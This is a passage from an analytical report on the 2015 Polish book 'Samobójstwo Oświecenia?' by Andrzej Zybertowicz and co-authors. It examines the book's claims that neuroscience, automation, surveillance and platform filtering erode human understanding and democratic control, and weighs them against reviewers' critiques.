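# "Samobójstwo Oświecenia?" (2015): Andrzej Zybertowicz and co-authors on neuroscience, technology and the human world

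## The book, its authors and the meaning of its title

*Samobójstwo Oświecenia? Jak neuronauka i nowe technologie pustoszą ludzki świat* ("The Suicide of the Enlightenment? How neuroscience and new technologies are devastating the human world") is a 522-page work of social theory in Polish, published by Kasper in Kraków in 2015. The sociologist Andrzej Zybertowicz wrote it with Maciej Gurtowski, Katarzyna Tamborska, Mateusz Trawiński and Jan Waszewski. The Enlightenment was the movement in eighteenth-century European thought that set reason and science against inherited authority. The authors focus on the ideal it left behind, the belief that people who use their own reason and gather more knowledge will make a better world. They think this belief has helped to produce sciences and machines that people may soon be unable to understand, direct or, in the worst case, survive.

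### The authors and their chapters

Zybertowicz has worked at Nicolaus Copernicus University in Toruń since 1977 and directed its Institute of Sociology from 1998 to 2006, according to Cybersecforum's *Andrzej Zybertowicz*, a 2017 conference biography. He was security adviser to Prime Minister Jarosław Kaczyński from July to November 2007 and to President Lech Kaczyński from January 2008, according to Warsaw Security Forum's *Andrzej Zybertowicz*. He was advising President Andrzej Duda by 2017 and still held that role in September 2024, when Dziennik.pl's *prof. Andrzej Zybertowicz* listed an interview with him as the president's adviser.

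The fullest account of who wrote what is Magala's (2016) long review in the journal *Studia Socjologiczne*, *Im mądrzej, tym głupiej* ("The Wiser, the More Foolish"). Magala calls the group "Toruń sociologists" and credits Zybertowicz with the opening statement of the argument, the final paragraph, and the chapters "Automation and the Digital Revolution" and "Technoscience and the Future of Power". (Technoscience is science and technology fused into one activity that changes the world as it studies it.) Waszewski and Zybertowicz wrote "Neuroscience, Its Technologies and Possibilities", and Waszewski alone wrote "The Evolution of Surveillance Systems". Gurtowski compared pictures of human nature in Enlightenment philosophy, neuroscience and sociological theory, while Trawiński examined the American documents that WikiLeaks published. Magala lists Tamborska as an author but doesn't mention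 her again, so her contribution remains unclear.

The statements that give the book its title and thesis use "we", but Zybertowicz wrote them, and at least one co-author, Gurtowski, is much friendlier to neuroscience than the subtitle suggests. This report's quotations and paraphrases of the book come from reviewers and scholars, as do the page numbers. Magala, who quotes it most among them, discloses that he and Zybertowicz attended the same doctoral classes in Poznań.

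### Kant's ideal and two objections to it

The classic statement of the Enlightenment ideal is Immanuel Kant's 1784 essay *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* Stylec (2016) quotes its central definition in *Neuronauka w perspektywie filozofii techniki i filozofii polityki*, an article that Zybertowicz's book largely inspired. Kant defined enlightenment as a person's way out of an immaturity for which that person is to blame. By immaturity he meant the inability to use one's own reason without someone else's guidance. People are to blame for it when they have enough reason but lack the resolve and courage to use it. Kant took his motto, *Sapere aude* ("dare to know"), from the Roman poet Horace.

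This definition implies that timidity holds people back. If so, almost anyone can overcome the problem, because almost everyone already has the abilities they need. Zybertowicz disputes this diagnosis on two grounds.

One is that Kant misjudged his audience. In Magala's summary, Kant addressed "dare to know" to solitary producers of knowledge and forgot that he was addressing a community, which ought to have a better grasp of "the social character of reason" (p. 39). Zybertowicz's use of the economist Friedrich Hayek helps to explain this phrase. He takes from Hayek the idea that scientific reason does not stand above culture and design it, even if some scientists see themselves as doing so. Reason evolved within culture and continues to change with it. On this view, someone who dares to think alone still uses concepts, habits and trusted authorities that other people have handed down.

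This reading is rather harsh on Kant, who did have a community in view. In the same essay he wrote that a person can barely escape immaturity alone, but that a public has a much better chance, provided its rulers leave it free to argue openly. The objection is stronger against the popular version of the ideal, in which each citizen need only think harder and read more, than against the essay itself.

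The other, more fundamental reason is Zybertowicz's view, as Stylec reports it, that people cannot carry out Kant's call at all, because it assumes a false picture of how they think. If that is right, courage won't help, and the ideas of the Enlightenment are a utopia that is still alive and attractive but whose effects differ from what its founders intended.

After the book came out, Zybertowicz partly explained what is false in the picture in an interview with Domarecki, *Andrzej Zybertowicz*, for the Polish journal *Teologia Polityczna*. He called it utopian to think that good mass education could turn nearly everyone into an enlightened citizen who can think critically and step back from their own religious or philosophical assumptions. He said that a large share of people, possibly most, either lack the genetic endowment for this kind of reflection or live in social settings that do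 not reward it.

He cited no research for the genetic half of that claim, and the two halves have quite different implications. Social settings can change, so a follower of Kant could treat their failings as reforms to make. A genetic limit would put Kant's ideal out of reach for the people it affected. Without evidence about human psychology, no one can say how much of that ideal the objection removes. This is awkward for the authors, because the obvious source of such evidence is the scientific study of the mind and brain, which they count among the chief dangers of the age.

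### The first main thesis

Magala identifies two main theses in the book. The first, which is closely related to the criticism of Kant, challenges the simple rule that the more knowledge we have, the better. The second concerns society's need for religion.

Magala illustrates the rule with a talk by the British science writer Matt Ridley, who compares a Stone Age cutting tool with a computer mouse. Both fit the hand and are about the same size and shape. People made the cutting tool in almost the same form for hundreds of thousands of years, using whatever stone lay nearby. The mouse changes radically every few years, and making it takes the work of millions of people around the world. Ridley concludes that the division of labour, and the exchange that goes with it, benefit everybody. Magala finds an unstated assumption behind this conclusion, that the more people multiply and spread their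 ideas, the better everyone will live.

Zybertowicz and his colleagues want this assumption examined carefully. Magala pointedly calls this examination *lustracja*, which in Polish politics means vetting public figures for past collaboration with the communist secret police. The word implies that the public should now check the record of an idea it has trusted for two centuries.

So far this is a modest demand. Ridley himself could accept it and expect the assumption to survive the examination. But the authors also hold that neglecting the examination may end in tragedy, and that the tragedy has already started. A reader can agree to the demand and still want a great deal of proof for this claim about the actual state of the world.

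Kuziak (2023), in *Kontroświeceniowcy z III Rzeczypospolitej. Rekonesans*, a survey of Polish critics of the Enlightenment since 1989, notes that Zybertowicz declares himself a supporter of rationalism, above all of reason's right to question itself. Magala quotes the same right from p. 431 as the part of the Enlightenment that Zybertowicz considers worth keeping. The thesis should therefore not be read as hostile to reason. Zybertowicz also attacks the irrationalism of postmodern thinkers and traces it back to the Enlightenment, a claim that Kuziak marks with an exclamation mark. His stance on technology is similar. In Science in Poland's *Techno-enthusiasm is probably the most dangerous of modern ideologies, says sociologist* (2021), he called himself a "techno-realist", in contrast to sceptics who want to fight technology.

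Zybertowicz himself calls the project "disenchanting the Enlightenment" (p. 27). Sociologists since Max Weber have described modern science as disenchanting the world by driving out magic and mystery, and Zybertowicz proposes to do the same to science's own prestige. He writes that the starting point would be "a rational choice of the irrational essence of humanity". Magala addresses the apparent paradox by explaining that "irrational" here marks a contrast with the algorithm, and with the hope that a single automatic procedure could work out the best conditions of life for everyone. It does not mean perverse or self-defeating. The reader must still take it largely on trust that such a choice can be rational, since the passage gives no test for telling an essential human trait from a mere habit.

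### Two outcomes, and what counts as suicide

Zybertowicz states the central claim on p. 12, in a sentence that Magala quotes. He writes that a process has begun that may "deprive people of the ability to understand their fate" in its milder variant, and may wipe out humanity in its extreme one.

Zybertowicz states outright that the process has begun, but says only that each outcome may follow, and the title ends in a question mark. He uses the word "suicide" for only one outcome, explaining in parentheses that the loss of understanding would be "the suicide of the Enlightenment". The word fits because the Enlightenment promised that people would understand their situation by their own reason. If they lose the capacity to do so, that promise has failed, even if everyone is still alive and perhaps quite comfortable. Human extinction would also end the Enlightenment.

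Kuziak, citing p. 14, gives the title phrase a stronger and a weaker sense. The stronger is the destruction of humanity, as on p. 12. The weaker is a departure from rationalism, which is not quite the same as the milder outcome on p. 12, losing the ability to understand one's fate. People can turn away from rationalism while the world is still intelligible, as Zybertowicz thinks the postmodernists did. An engineer can also remain a convinced rationalist while working on a system that no one can follow from end to end. The two ideas probably meet in the long run, since people who find that reasoning no longer gets them anywhere have little motive to continue. Still, the sentence on p. 12 is in Zybertowicz's own words and Kuziak's version is a paraphrase, so the loss of understanding is the safer reading of the milder outcome.

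Zybertowicz's own remarks to Domarecki complicate that reading. He said that for most people in most periods the world was probably incomprehensible anyway, or they found the source of understanding outside it, in religion or art. He added that most people likely don't want to understand the whole philosophically, and get by if they understand the parts of life tied to their daily routines. If he is right, it is unclear what most people are about to lose, since they never had an understanding of the world.

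The most promising way to repair the argument is to read "fate" narrowly. In the same interview Zybertowicz drew on the British sociologist Anthony Giddens's notion of ontological security, a person's sense of keeping some influence over the events that matter to them. A medieval farmer had no theory of the cosmos but knew his fields, his neighbours and the people he owed rent to. If technology takes away this local knowledge, the loss is real and new. People lose agency, the ability to understand their situation and act on it by their own decisions. Defined this way, the milder outcome is something researchers could look for, though they would need evidence about everyday work and home life, not only the frontiers of science.

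### Why "suicide" and not "murder"

Zybertowicz blames the Enlightenment itself, rather than its enemies, for its death. As Kuziak paraphrases him, the Enlightenment's rational utopia and devotion to progress set off destructive processes, and its project of emancipation turned into servitude.

Magala places the book in a line of criticism that begins with Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, German philosophers who fled Hitler. In *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, which first appeared in 1944, they already wrote of enlightenment destroying itself. They were responding to the catastrophe of fascism, whereas Zybertowicz, as Kuziak observes, bases his argument on the modern natural and technical sciences.

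His version of the mechanism can be pieced together from Stylec's summary and the later interview. According to Enlightenment thinking, if people cleared away gods and superstition, science would make the world understandable and technology would bring it under control. People acted on this advice with enormous success. But scientific and technical knowledge also transforms the world, adding new layers that nobody yet understands. Zybertowicz compares them to the horizon, which retreats as one walks towards it. Meanwhile people pass more and more of their thinking to automated systems, which, he told Domarecki, is completely at odds with *Sapere aude*. In Stylec's rendering of p. 431, faith in the growth of science has helped to create a world whose mechanisms prevent the Enlightenment ideal from coming true.

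This is why the damage comes from the success of the search for knowledge rather than its failure. If the search had stalled in 1800, people would have no machines to delegate their thinking to.

The word "suicide" normally implies intention, but Zybertowicz describes effects that nobody intended. Something like "fatal side effect" would fit his account better. More seriously, the image of the retreating horizon shows only that understanding is never complete. For the ideal to undo itself, the part of the world that people do not understand has to grow faster than their understanding, and in places where this reduces their control over their own lives. The image does not establish that. In mathematics or medicine, a new discovery often raises new questions and still leaves people better able to act than before.

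## Neuroscience and the changing picture of the human being

Brain research is the first field in which the authors try to show that more knowledge can leave people with less control over their lives. Waszewski and Zybertowicz make most of the case in their joint chapter. Magala calls cognitive science, the wider study of thinking, the Trojan horse through which neuroscience first entered the humanities. Neuroscience has since moved into philosophy, social psychology and management. The authors fear that it may eventually rebuild "the architecture of our consciousness" (p. 63).

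### From brain scans to social change

Waszewski and Zybertowicz define neuroscience by what it lets people do. In a passage that Stylec quotes from p. 61, they say its essence is to supply efficient tools that link states of mind "in a deterministic mode" to brain states that people can identify in practice and, to some extent, influence. On p. 62 they call neuroscience a field that is bringing about another deep turning point in civilisation.

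The rest of the argument builds on this definition. Someone who knows which brain state goes with craving or trust, and can alter it, can produce or suppress the feeling. Doctors want this ability to treat depression, addiction and memory loss. Companies and governments want it too, because customers and citizens act on what they feel. The social world also depends partly on the mind, since markets, courts and elections all depend on people thinking and choosing in familiar ways. The book therefore concludes that nobody can separate learning about the brain and mind from changing the social world (p. 431).

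The definition describes an ambition more accurately than it describes the tools the book lists. On p. 64 the book names ten types of research and diagnostic instrument, taken from an article on data protection. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) follows changes in blood oxygen as a sign of which regions are active. Positron emission tomography (PET) traces a radioactive substance through the body. All ten measure the brain, but changing what a person feels requires a drug, an electrical stimulus or a well-made message. "Deterministic" is also too strong, because the same brain region is active in many different states of mind, so a scan usually supports no more than an educated guess.

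The claim that research and social change are inseparable is weak when applied to devices, because a hospital can scan a patient without sending the results to an advertiser, and a law can forbid it to send them. The claim is stronger when applied to ideas, because judges who came to believe that brain states determine what people do might punish differently, even if no one intervened in anyone's brain.

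Zybertowicz has long held a view of this kind. In *Przyrodoznawstwo a humanistyka w ujęciu teorii kultury* ("Natural Science and the Humanities in Terms of a Theory of Culture"), Zybertowicz (1995) quoted the British sociologist Harry Collins's view that transforming knowledge means transforming social order, and argued that every new success in controlling phenomena rearranges some part of social practice, however small. He was describing all science, so to single out neuroscience, the authors have to show which social practices it rearranges and how much.

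### Neuromarketing and the programming of needs

Their main example is neuromarketing, the use of brain research to study how consumers respond to products and advertising. Researchers show volunteers an advertisement, record their brain activity and look for responses that correlate with later purchases. The method is attractive because people are poor judges of their own motives. According to Darázs, who reviewed work at a Slovak neuromarketing laboratory, people's answers seem less likely to be true the more consciously they think them over.

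Osiński (2018), in *Technologie informatyczne neuronauk w przekazie medialnym* ("Information Technologies of the Neurosciences in Media Communication"), cites the book's pages on "neuromanipulation" (pp. 84–93) and shares its worries, but acknowledges the practical limits. fMRI and PET studies are very expensive, and few centres can run them. An fMRI session lasts less than twenty minutes, while people spend hours a day online, and they may react differently in a scanner than at home.

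He recommends brain–computer interfaces instead, which are already popular with gamers. These devices pick up electrical signals from the brain and let a user steer a computer by concentrating or relaxing. They can also record brain activity while someone looks at a website. A media company could then design its next items to trigger behaviour it had identified in advance.

This possibility connects neuromarketing to the book's thesis. Leszczyński (2018), in *Człowiek wobec kłamstwa w technologii i technonauce* ("The Human Being and Falsehood in Technology and Technoscience"), warns that people whom marketers influence this way stop understanding what is happening to them. They lose agency, because nobody can resist an influence without noticing it.

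Waszewski and Zybertowicz go much further. According to Magala, they state explicitly that neuromarketing could lead to the genetic programming of artificial needs, and that satisfying those needs could secure control over large populations. Magala compares this with the warnings of Herbert Marcuse, a philosopher popular with the 1960s counterculture, who thought elites keep their position by creating needs and then meeting them.

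Magala agrees that brain research is spreading into business. He mentions an economist colleague in Rotterdam who took a medical degree in middle age and now publishes on the genetic peculiarities of the most effective salespeople's brains. But he objects that Waszewski and Zybertowicz offer no proof, relying mainly on arguments about human solidarity shifting towards certain animals and about the worth of moral traditions. In his view, Gurtowski's chapter offers no proof either.

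The objection seems right. Arguments about animals and tradition might explain why people would put up with such control, but neither they nor the research on salespeople can show that it would work. Even if successful sellers share certain genes, nobody has learned from this how to give a customer a craving.

Darázs likens neuroscientists in this field to weather forecasters, because they turn complex data into predictions. The comparison is a little too comforting, because an advertiser, unlike a forecaster, can change the outcome by changing the advertisement. A company could test ten versions of a film on forty volunteers and show the best one to millions of people whose brains it has never scanned. This would make persuasion more effective, which is worth worrying about, but it is still far from programming a need. Disterheft also reports in a doctoral thesis that neuromarketing considerably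 disappointed the first companies to invest in it.

Brain technology has made clearer progress in medicine. Researchers have implanted electrodes that let paralysed people move a cursor or turn attempted speech into text. Lawmakers have started to respond. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information derived from it. In Poland, Adam Mickiewicz University's *Mental privacy and neurotechnology risks* (2025) describes a paper by Łukasz Szoszkiewicz in the journal *EMBO Reports*. He proposes strengthening existing data protection rules with a broad approach to neural data. Such rules could restrict who collects and sells brain recordings, but they would do little about the company with forty volunteers, who might all have consented.

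### Does neuroscience discover the mind or construct it?

On p. 74 Zybertowicz asks whether neuroscience helps people understand human nature more deeply or programmes them to see it in a particular way. To argue for the second answer, he draws on the Polish scholar Mateusz Hohol, who divides cognitive neuroscience into three paradigms, or broad research frameworks. One treats the mind as a computer that processes information. Another, inspired by evolutionary psychology, treats it as a set of solutions to problems that human ancestors faced. In the third, thinking depends on a living body and a surrounding culture. According to Stylec, Zybertowicz thinks that the differences between these frameworks may confirm that researchers construct the properties of the mind rather than discover them.

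Different frameworks for studying the mind can be compatible because they often ask different questions. In studying the fear of heights, for example, a researcher who thinks of the mind as a computer might ask how the brain combines signals from the eyes and the inner ear to estimate danger. An evolutionary psychologist might ask why natural selection favoured the fear, and someone from the embodied school might ask how posture, or a childhood in the mountains, alters it. They could all be right. The frameworks do conflict on some points, such as whether a mind could run on a machine without a body. In those cases at least one of them is wrong, but that only means the science is unfinished.

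Zybertowicz could draw a better argument from the philosophy of science. Bińczyk (2013), who counts his constructivism among the best developed in Poland, discusses the idea that evidence "underdetermines" theory in *(Post)constructivism on Technoscience*. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that an experiment never tests a single hypothesis. When a prediction fails, the researcher learns that at least one of a group of assumptions is wrong, but not which one. If a scan doesn't show the expected response, the theory of fear may be wrong, or the assumption that blood oxygen is a good sign of thinking. Researchers have to decide which to give up. Every description of the mind therefore depends partly on decisions, but the claim that those decisions create the thing described needs further argument.

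Zybertowicz took that step in 1995, when he wrote that people cut the objects of knowledge out of a shapeless reality, that their decisions play an irreducible part in this, and that there is nothing with a definite shape already there for researchers to find. Yet he treated his position as compatible with a minimal realism, on which something independent of us largely settles whether our guesses are accurate. He also gave a social explanation of why natural scientists agree, which is that their theories win assent by giving people control over phenomena. On that account, a neuroscience with one paradigm would be just as constructed as one with three, so the number of paradigms is not evidence for or against the claim that neuroscience is constructed.

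The book's warning depends on this minimal realism, because a tool for manipulating minds is dangerous only if brains respond to it in a regular way. Bińczyk would resist the further conclusion that a theory must mirror reality to succeed, since in her view laboratories can get repeatable results by building and manipulating models. But an advertiser or a government would pay for repeatable results even if the theory behind them didn't mirror reality.

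The claim that neuroscience makes the mind as well as studying it is more plausible if it means that people who learn a theory about themselves may change in response, an effect the philosopher Ian Hacking called looping. For example, a man who hears that his depression is a chemical fault may stop asking what is wrong with his job. Hohol (2012), in *Nie należy zaniedbywać (neuro)nauki o pięknie* ("The (Neuro)science of Beauty Should Not Be Neglected"), describes neuroscience as a scientific revolution whose bold theories radically change the meaning of familiar concepts, including free choice. If he is right, neuroscience gives people plenty to respond to, but it would take surveys and experiments to find out how far they do.

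### Metzinger on free will and consciousness

The book cites the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger on the new picture of the human being (pp. 134–135), which he thinks is emerging from cognitive neuroscience, the philosophy of mind, genetics and evolutionary biology. In this picture, people have no free will, and they are the only feeling creatures in their limited corner of reality for whom their own existence is a theoretical problem. Metzinger wrote in 2009 that knowledge of the mind had grown without coordination, in an ethical vacuum and without political reflection. He wants philosophers and scientists to explain the findings to everyone else.

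He also calls for an "ethics of consciousness". Medicine and pharmacology can already alter states of consciousness, and people may begin to induce some of these states too often. Should governments control the technologies that enhance thinking? Who should benefit from them, and in what circumstances? Stylec would ask the same questions about all of neuroscience.

Metzinger understandably appeals to Zybertowicz and his co-authors, since he supports neuroscience but shares their alarm about it. Like him, they complain that the humanities can't keep up with it. If people have no free will, it is also hard to blame them, as Kant did, for failing to use their own reason. But a constructivist can't simply treat the absence of free will as a finding, because if neuroscience constructs the mind's properties, it has constructed this one too. The authors can still fear what will happen to courts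 and schools if the public believes that free will doesn't exist, whether or not that is true.

The philosophers Slaby and Heilinger, in *Lost in phenospace*, call Metzinger's metaphysics self-defeating and at odds with any sensible understanding of how science reveals the world. They also find his ethics strange because it moves attention from what people do to their states of consciousness.

Metzinger's remedy is also awkward for the Toruń authors. Fink (2018), in *The Concept of a Bewusstseinskultur*, explains that Metzinger wants a "consciousness culture", a way for society to deal with the new science of experience and the growing power to manipulate it. Such a culture would require a society-wide commitment to empirical evidence, thorough scientific theory and rational deliberation, which is the Enlightenment ideal applied to the brain. *Consciousness Revolutions*, a review of Metzinger's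 book *The Ego Tunnel*, likewise welcomes his account of the self as a major contribution to "the ongoing project of scientific enlightenment". The Toruń authors read the same findings as a threat to the Enlightenment, but a sympathetic reader can see them as its next stage.

### Gurtowski's advice to sociologists

Gurtowski is closer to that reader than to his co-authors. He asks in his chapter which sociological theories could survive the loss of the Enlightenment's picture of the human being, and looks at how each theory conceives of the "actor", the person who acts in society. He finds that this conception "is not heavily burdened with Enlightenment ideas" (p. 186) in functionalism, structuralism, network theory and evolutionism, so he expects these theories to survive the crisis. He is less hopeful about symbolic interactionism, which studies how people create meanings when they interact,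 and about rational choice theory, which explains behaviour by how people choose means to their ends.

The division makes sense because a network theorist can explain how a rumour spreads from who knows whom, with little need to consider whether anyone thought it over, whereas rational choice theory can explain little without people who weigh their options.

Gurtowski therefore tells sociologists to accept the advance of cognitive science and use neuroscience. His model is the American sociologist Randall Collins's work on interaction rituals, which explains social bonds by the shared attention and emotion of people who are physically together. In return, he says, sociologists should give up the dream of designing a better social order, which goes back to Auguste Comte, the nineteenth-century founder of sociology.

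Gurtowski and Zybertowicz agree on this last point, since Zybertowicz also denies that scientific reason can stand above culture and plan it. But their views on neuroscience are hard to reconcile, even if we read Gurtowski as advising scholars about theory and Zybertowicz as warning citizens about companies and governments. This is because the book concludes that nobody can study the mind without changing the social world (p. 431). If so, sociologists who take up neuroscience help to change it, whatever their intentions.

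Gurtowski's chapter also casts doubt on the milder form of the "suicide". If several schools of sociology can explain social life without the Enlightenment's self-directing individual, people could lose that picture of themselves and still understand much of their situation. Zybertowicz would have to show that they also lose the ability to act on that understanding.

Magala suspects that Zybertowicz himself did not find the warnings about neuroscience convincing enough, and that reading Gurtowski's chapter persuaded him to look for stronger arguments in technical progress. Magala finds those more serious arguments in the chapter on automation and the digital revolution.

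## Automation, surveillance and the loss of democratic control

Zybertowicz begins his argument about automation by conceding that civilisation advances by sparing people from having to think everything through, an idea he takes from Hayek and the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead. In Magala's account of the argument, people can leave much to automatic processes and to routine ways of working together. Whitehead had mathematics in mind, where good notation lets a child do sums that scholars once found too hard. Hayek applied the idea to prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers worldwide use less of it, although hardly any of them know the cause of the shortage.

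Zybertowicz worries that automated processes push out processes that people used to control consciously (p. 196). On its own, this is only a gloomier description of what Whitehead considered progress, since a child who has mastered long division has also stopped thinking about each step. Zybertowicz therefore needs a reason to believe that digital automation is different.

### A tool more powerful than its user

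Zybertowicz writes that a computer connected to a network is the first tool "more powerful than its user" (p. 190). Cranes are also stronger than their operators, so the claim makes more sense if it concerns the other people on the network. A networked computer serves its owner, but it also runs the software of companies that know far more about the owner than the owner knows about them. Zybertowicz calls the Internet a tool for the "quasi-voluntary" selling off of privacy (p. 199). The "quasi" is fair, because people do click "I agree" but rarely know what they are giving away. On this reading, though, the extra power belongs to the companies, so the computer is still under human control, but not entirely its owner's.

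Zybertowicz also repeats Hayek's warning that any attempt to use new technologies, including genetic engineering, to build a whole new social order must produce unintended side effects (p. 227). Some will be dangerous, partly because they lead people to act against basic moral standards. Hayek reasoned that no planner can collect the knowledge a society runs on, because it is scattered among millions of people. Soviet collectivisation is a grim example. But "must" is a strong word, and it isn't obvious who is now trying to build such an order. The warning would apply well to a state breeding programme, but it fits the digital revolution badly, because most of that revolution grew out of separate firms selling separate products, the kind of unplanned growth Hayek admired.

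Zybertowicz then asks whether anyone responsibly supervises and monitors the global changes now under way. Magala compares this to a nervous passenger asking whether there is a pilot on board, and lists other writers who have asked the same question, including Evgeny Morozov on the dark side of the Internet and Joris Luyendijk on the financial system. Hayek would have found the question odd, since a market has no pilot and in his view does better without one. Zybertowicz can follow Hayek and still want supervision only if supervision means the power to stop particular things, as a food inspector can close a kitchen without choosing its menu.

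Zybertowicz asks whether there are thought processes or kinds of human contact that people must not automate, because they form the core of humanity and changing them would end the human world as we know it (p. 232). Magala calls the question very important. But the book gives no test for identifying this core, just as it gives none for the "irrational essence" on p. 27. Many people would mind if a machine wrote their condolence letters, while few regret the loss of mental arithmetic, but the strength of such feelings is not quite a criterion.

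### The computer mouse

Magala clarifies the dispute by returning to Matt Ridley's example of the computer mouse, which no one knows how to make from start to finish. The engineer who designs the circuit can't refine the oil that becomes the plastic, and the refinery workers have probably never thought about computer mice. Ridley is delighted that millions of strangers can cooperate so well while knowing so little. Magala observes that Zybertowicz draws the opposite lesson, that people are losing their grasp of the world they have made.

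Within a single paragraph, Leszczyński moves from the idea that nobody understands the whole to the idea that nobody controls it, a step that is easy to take without noticing. He writes that probably no one knows any longer how the world's financial markets really work or who controls them. He then says that some technological processes no longer depend on human beings, since computers do the calculating and algorithms are becoming incomprehensible even to their makers.

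Control requires much less than full understanding. Drivers who can't name any part of a gearbox can still stop the car if they notice the danger and the brakes work in time. Zybertowicz would have to show that people can't notice the harm, that they can't stop it, or that those who could stop it have no reason to. The example of the computer mouse shows none of this. Buyers return a broken mouse, and if enough of them do, the manufacturer looks for the faulty part.

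Financial markets are a harder case. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. An automatic five-second halt in futures trading helped to stop the fall, even though no one understood the system at that moment. American regulators took nearly five months to publish their explanation. People had designed the halt in advance, but a machine triggered it, which Zybertowicz could fairly cite in support of his argument.

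The mouse is also a poor example for him because nobody ever knew how to make one alone, so automation displaced no conscious control. Flying is closer to what he describes on p. 196. In 2009 the autopilot of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors. The crew put the aircraft into a stall while flying by hand and did not recover, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators recommended more training in manual flying. Automation had left the pilots formally in charge but with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions. Airlines can measure this kind of loss and train pilots to counter it. Supporting the book's larger claim would require cases in which a whole society has lost a skill and can't get it back.

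### Surveillance, filtering and leaks

Waszewski's chapter deals with surveillance, which the people affected may not notice. He points out that the cost of storing digital data is falling fast, which makes it increasingly feasible to "collect everything" in case the secret services, the police or businesses need it later (p. 245). When storage was expensive, an agency had to decide in advance whom to watch, and a judge could ask why. Once keeping everything costs less than selecting what to keep, the agency can collect data first and find reasons for it afterwards.

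Courts can still object to surveillance. In 2014 the European Union's highest court struck down a directive that required telephone companies to keep records of everyone's calls, although several governments kept defending similar national rules. Cheap storage makes surveillance tempting, but laws and budgets still affect how much of it happens.

Waszewski also expects companies to profit from scanning the brains of computer game players through the brain–computer interfaces that some of them use (p. 293). Leszczyński treats this as a threat to brain privacy, and notes that the same part of the book covers brain experiments funded by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The commercial forecast is the weaker half of the chapter, because consumer headsets pick up a noisy signal and games companies can already learn a great deal from what players click on, what they buy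 and when they give up.

Zybertowicz writes that Facebook's filtering of posts shows that automated tools already exist for the wholesale management of social moods and even of the ties between people (p. 380). Facebook had tested the effect on moods in an experiment published in 2014, in which Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock hid some emotional posts from the feeds of nearly 690,000 users without telling them. Users who saw fewer positive posts went on to write about one fewer positive word per thousand, an effect too small to be called "management". His claim about ties is more plausible, because cousins may drift apart without knowing why if a feed stops showing one of them the other's news, but the experiment did not measure that.

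Filtering is still the best example so far of harm that people can't easily notice, since nobody sees the posts that Facebook leaves out. Zybertowicz quotes an image from the journalist Grzegorz Górny, in which the apostles fished for souls with a rod by speaking to people directly, Gutenberg's press fished with a net, and electronic media change the water. Magala calls this "ecological violence", which means imposing views by altering the whole environment in which people communicate, so that a monologue can pass for a dialogue.

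Even here, control has turned out to be possible. Since 2023 European Union law has required the largest platforms to offer users a feed that does not rely on profiling. That does not mean many people choose it, and a follower of Zybertowicz would say that most are content with the profiled one.

Magala thinks that Zybertowicz should have gone further, above all in examining how Google profiles its search users. In his view, profiling splits the population into gated estates, where an investor sees a world of shares to buy and a football fan sees one of television channels and supporters' clubs. He adds that Waszewski's chapter only partly fills the gap. The criticism is a good one because profiling directly affects democracy. Citizens who see different worlds will find it hard to agree on what their rulers have done. But Magala's example shows less separation than "gated estates" suggests,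 since the investor can easily search for football scores. It is more worrying when two people type the same words about a disputed political question, get different answers, and each take theirs to be the general view.

Trawiński's chapter considers governments as the targets of surveillance. He used the American documents released by WikiLeaks to reconstruct how the United States actually conducts its policy. Magala found the result very interesting because earlier researchers had to rely on the memoirs of retired diplomats, while Trawiński had papers that officials normally hide. Magala adds that governments everywhere produce more and more secret documents, and that leaks have become inevitable. Cheap storage also makes leaking easier. Chelsea Manning, an army analyst, could copy some 250,000 diplomatic cables because they took up so little space.

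The leaks complicate the picture of a world that nobody steers, because diplomatic papers are full of named people pursuing their own aims. This is to be expected, since officials write these papers and systems such as power grids leave no comparable record. The leaks also separate knowledge from control, in the opposite direction to the mouse. After 2010 anyone with an Internet connection could read how American diplomats dealt with their allies, but most readers had no more say over those dealings than before.

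### The people and the elites

In "Technoscience and the Future of Power", Zybertowicz discusses the people who have a say. He approvingly cites David Graeber, an Occupy Wall Street activist, and takes his main concepts from the Polish sociologist Mirosława Marody. Her "resources of social power" are roughly whatever enables people to get things done in a society, and her "systemic institutions" regulate access to them. Whoever controls this access also controls the chances of serious change. An election may replace part of the political elite, but serious change would mean what Marody calls a "redistribution of the system's resources" (p. 374).

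Zybertowicz distinguishes three such institutions. Culture controls the dominant ideology, the economy regulates who owns what, and political institutions coordinate the main structures of control in the nation state. Magala sees him here as an heir of left-wing social thought, which is surprising for an adviser to Poland's conservative presidents.

Under culture, Zybertowicz singles out Google, whose senior managers often appear in public alongside representatives of the US government. This is suggestive at most, since executives also meet officials to resist them. Under the economy, he points to Jean-Claude Juncker, who was president of the European Commission when the book came out. As Magala retells it, Juncker had earlier, as prime minister of Luxembourg, worked with Apple, Google, IKEA and hundreds of other businesses to create a tax haven for them. This is a much better example of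 people losing control, because when a company moves its profits to Luxembourg, taxpayers in other countries bear the cost and have no vote there. They can understand the arrangement once a newspaper explains it, but they have no authority that covers both countries, and neither automation nor the growth of science is the reason for that.

Zybertowicz concludes in the chapter that democracy is in crisis, and that the heart of the crisis may be the inability of "the people" to control "the elites" (p. 398). He later told Domarecki, in *Ideologia liberalna wpadła w pułapkę utopijności* ("Liberal Ideology Has Fallen into the Trap of Utopianism"), that democracy is supposed to cope with crises better than other systems, so if people keep saying it is in crisis, something more serious may be wrong.

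Democracy may be in crisis, but people also said so in the 1930s and the 1970s. To show a loss of control, Zybertowicz would need to say when the people had more of it. He could perhaps point to Western Europe in the decades after 1945, with its mass parties and strong unions, but not to Poland, which had no free elections then. In October 2015, the year the book appeared, Polish voters removed a party that had governed for eight years. By Marody's standard, which few elections anywhere have met, that was only a change of personnel.

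This chapter is in tension with the one on automation, because if elites control society, someone is in charge, though not the voters. Zybertowicz considers both possibilities early in the book, where he draws on the American sociologist C. Wright Mills (p. 55). Mills warned about military and industrial elites who work partly in secret, and also about impersonal systems of technical and procedural rationality that could turn people into "cheerful robots". The second danger is close to what the book calls power without a subject, in which systems and procedures exercise control and no identifiable person or group decides. For example, a bank clerk who refuses a loan because of a credit score can't change the score. The firm that calculates it is following a formula, and the formula follows rules that a regulator wrote years ago for some other purpose. Citizens can vote out a minister or sue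 a company, but a refusal like this gives them no obvious person to blame. Someone could still rewrite the formula, so the absence of a decision-maker is usually a matter of degree.

### The forecast of 2015 and its later version

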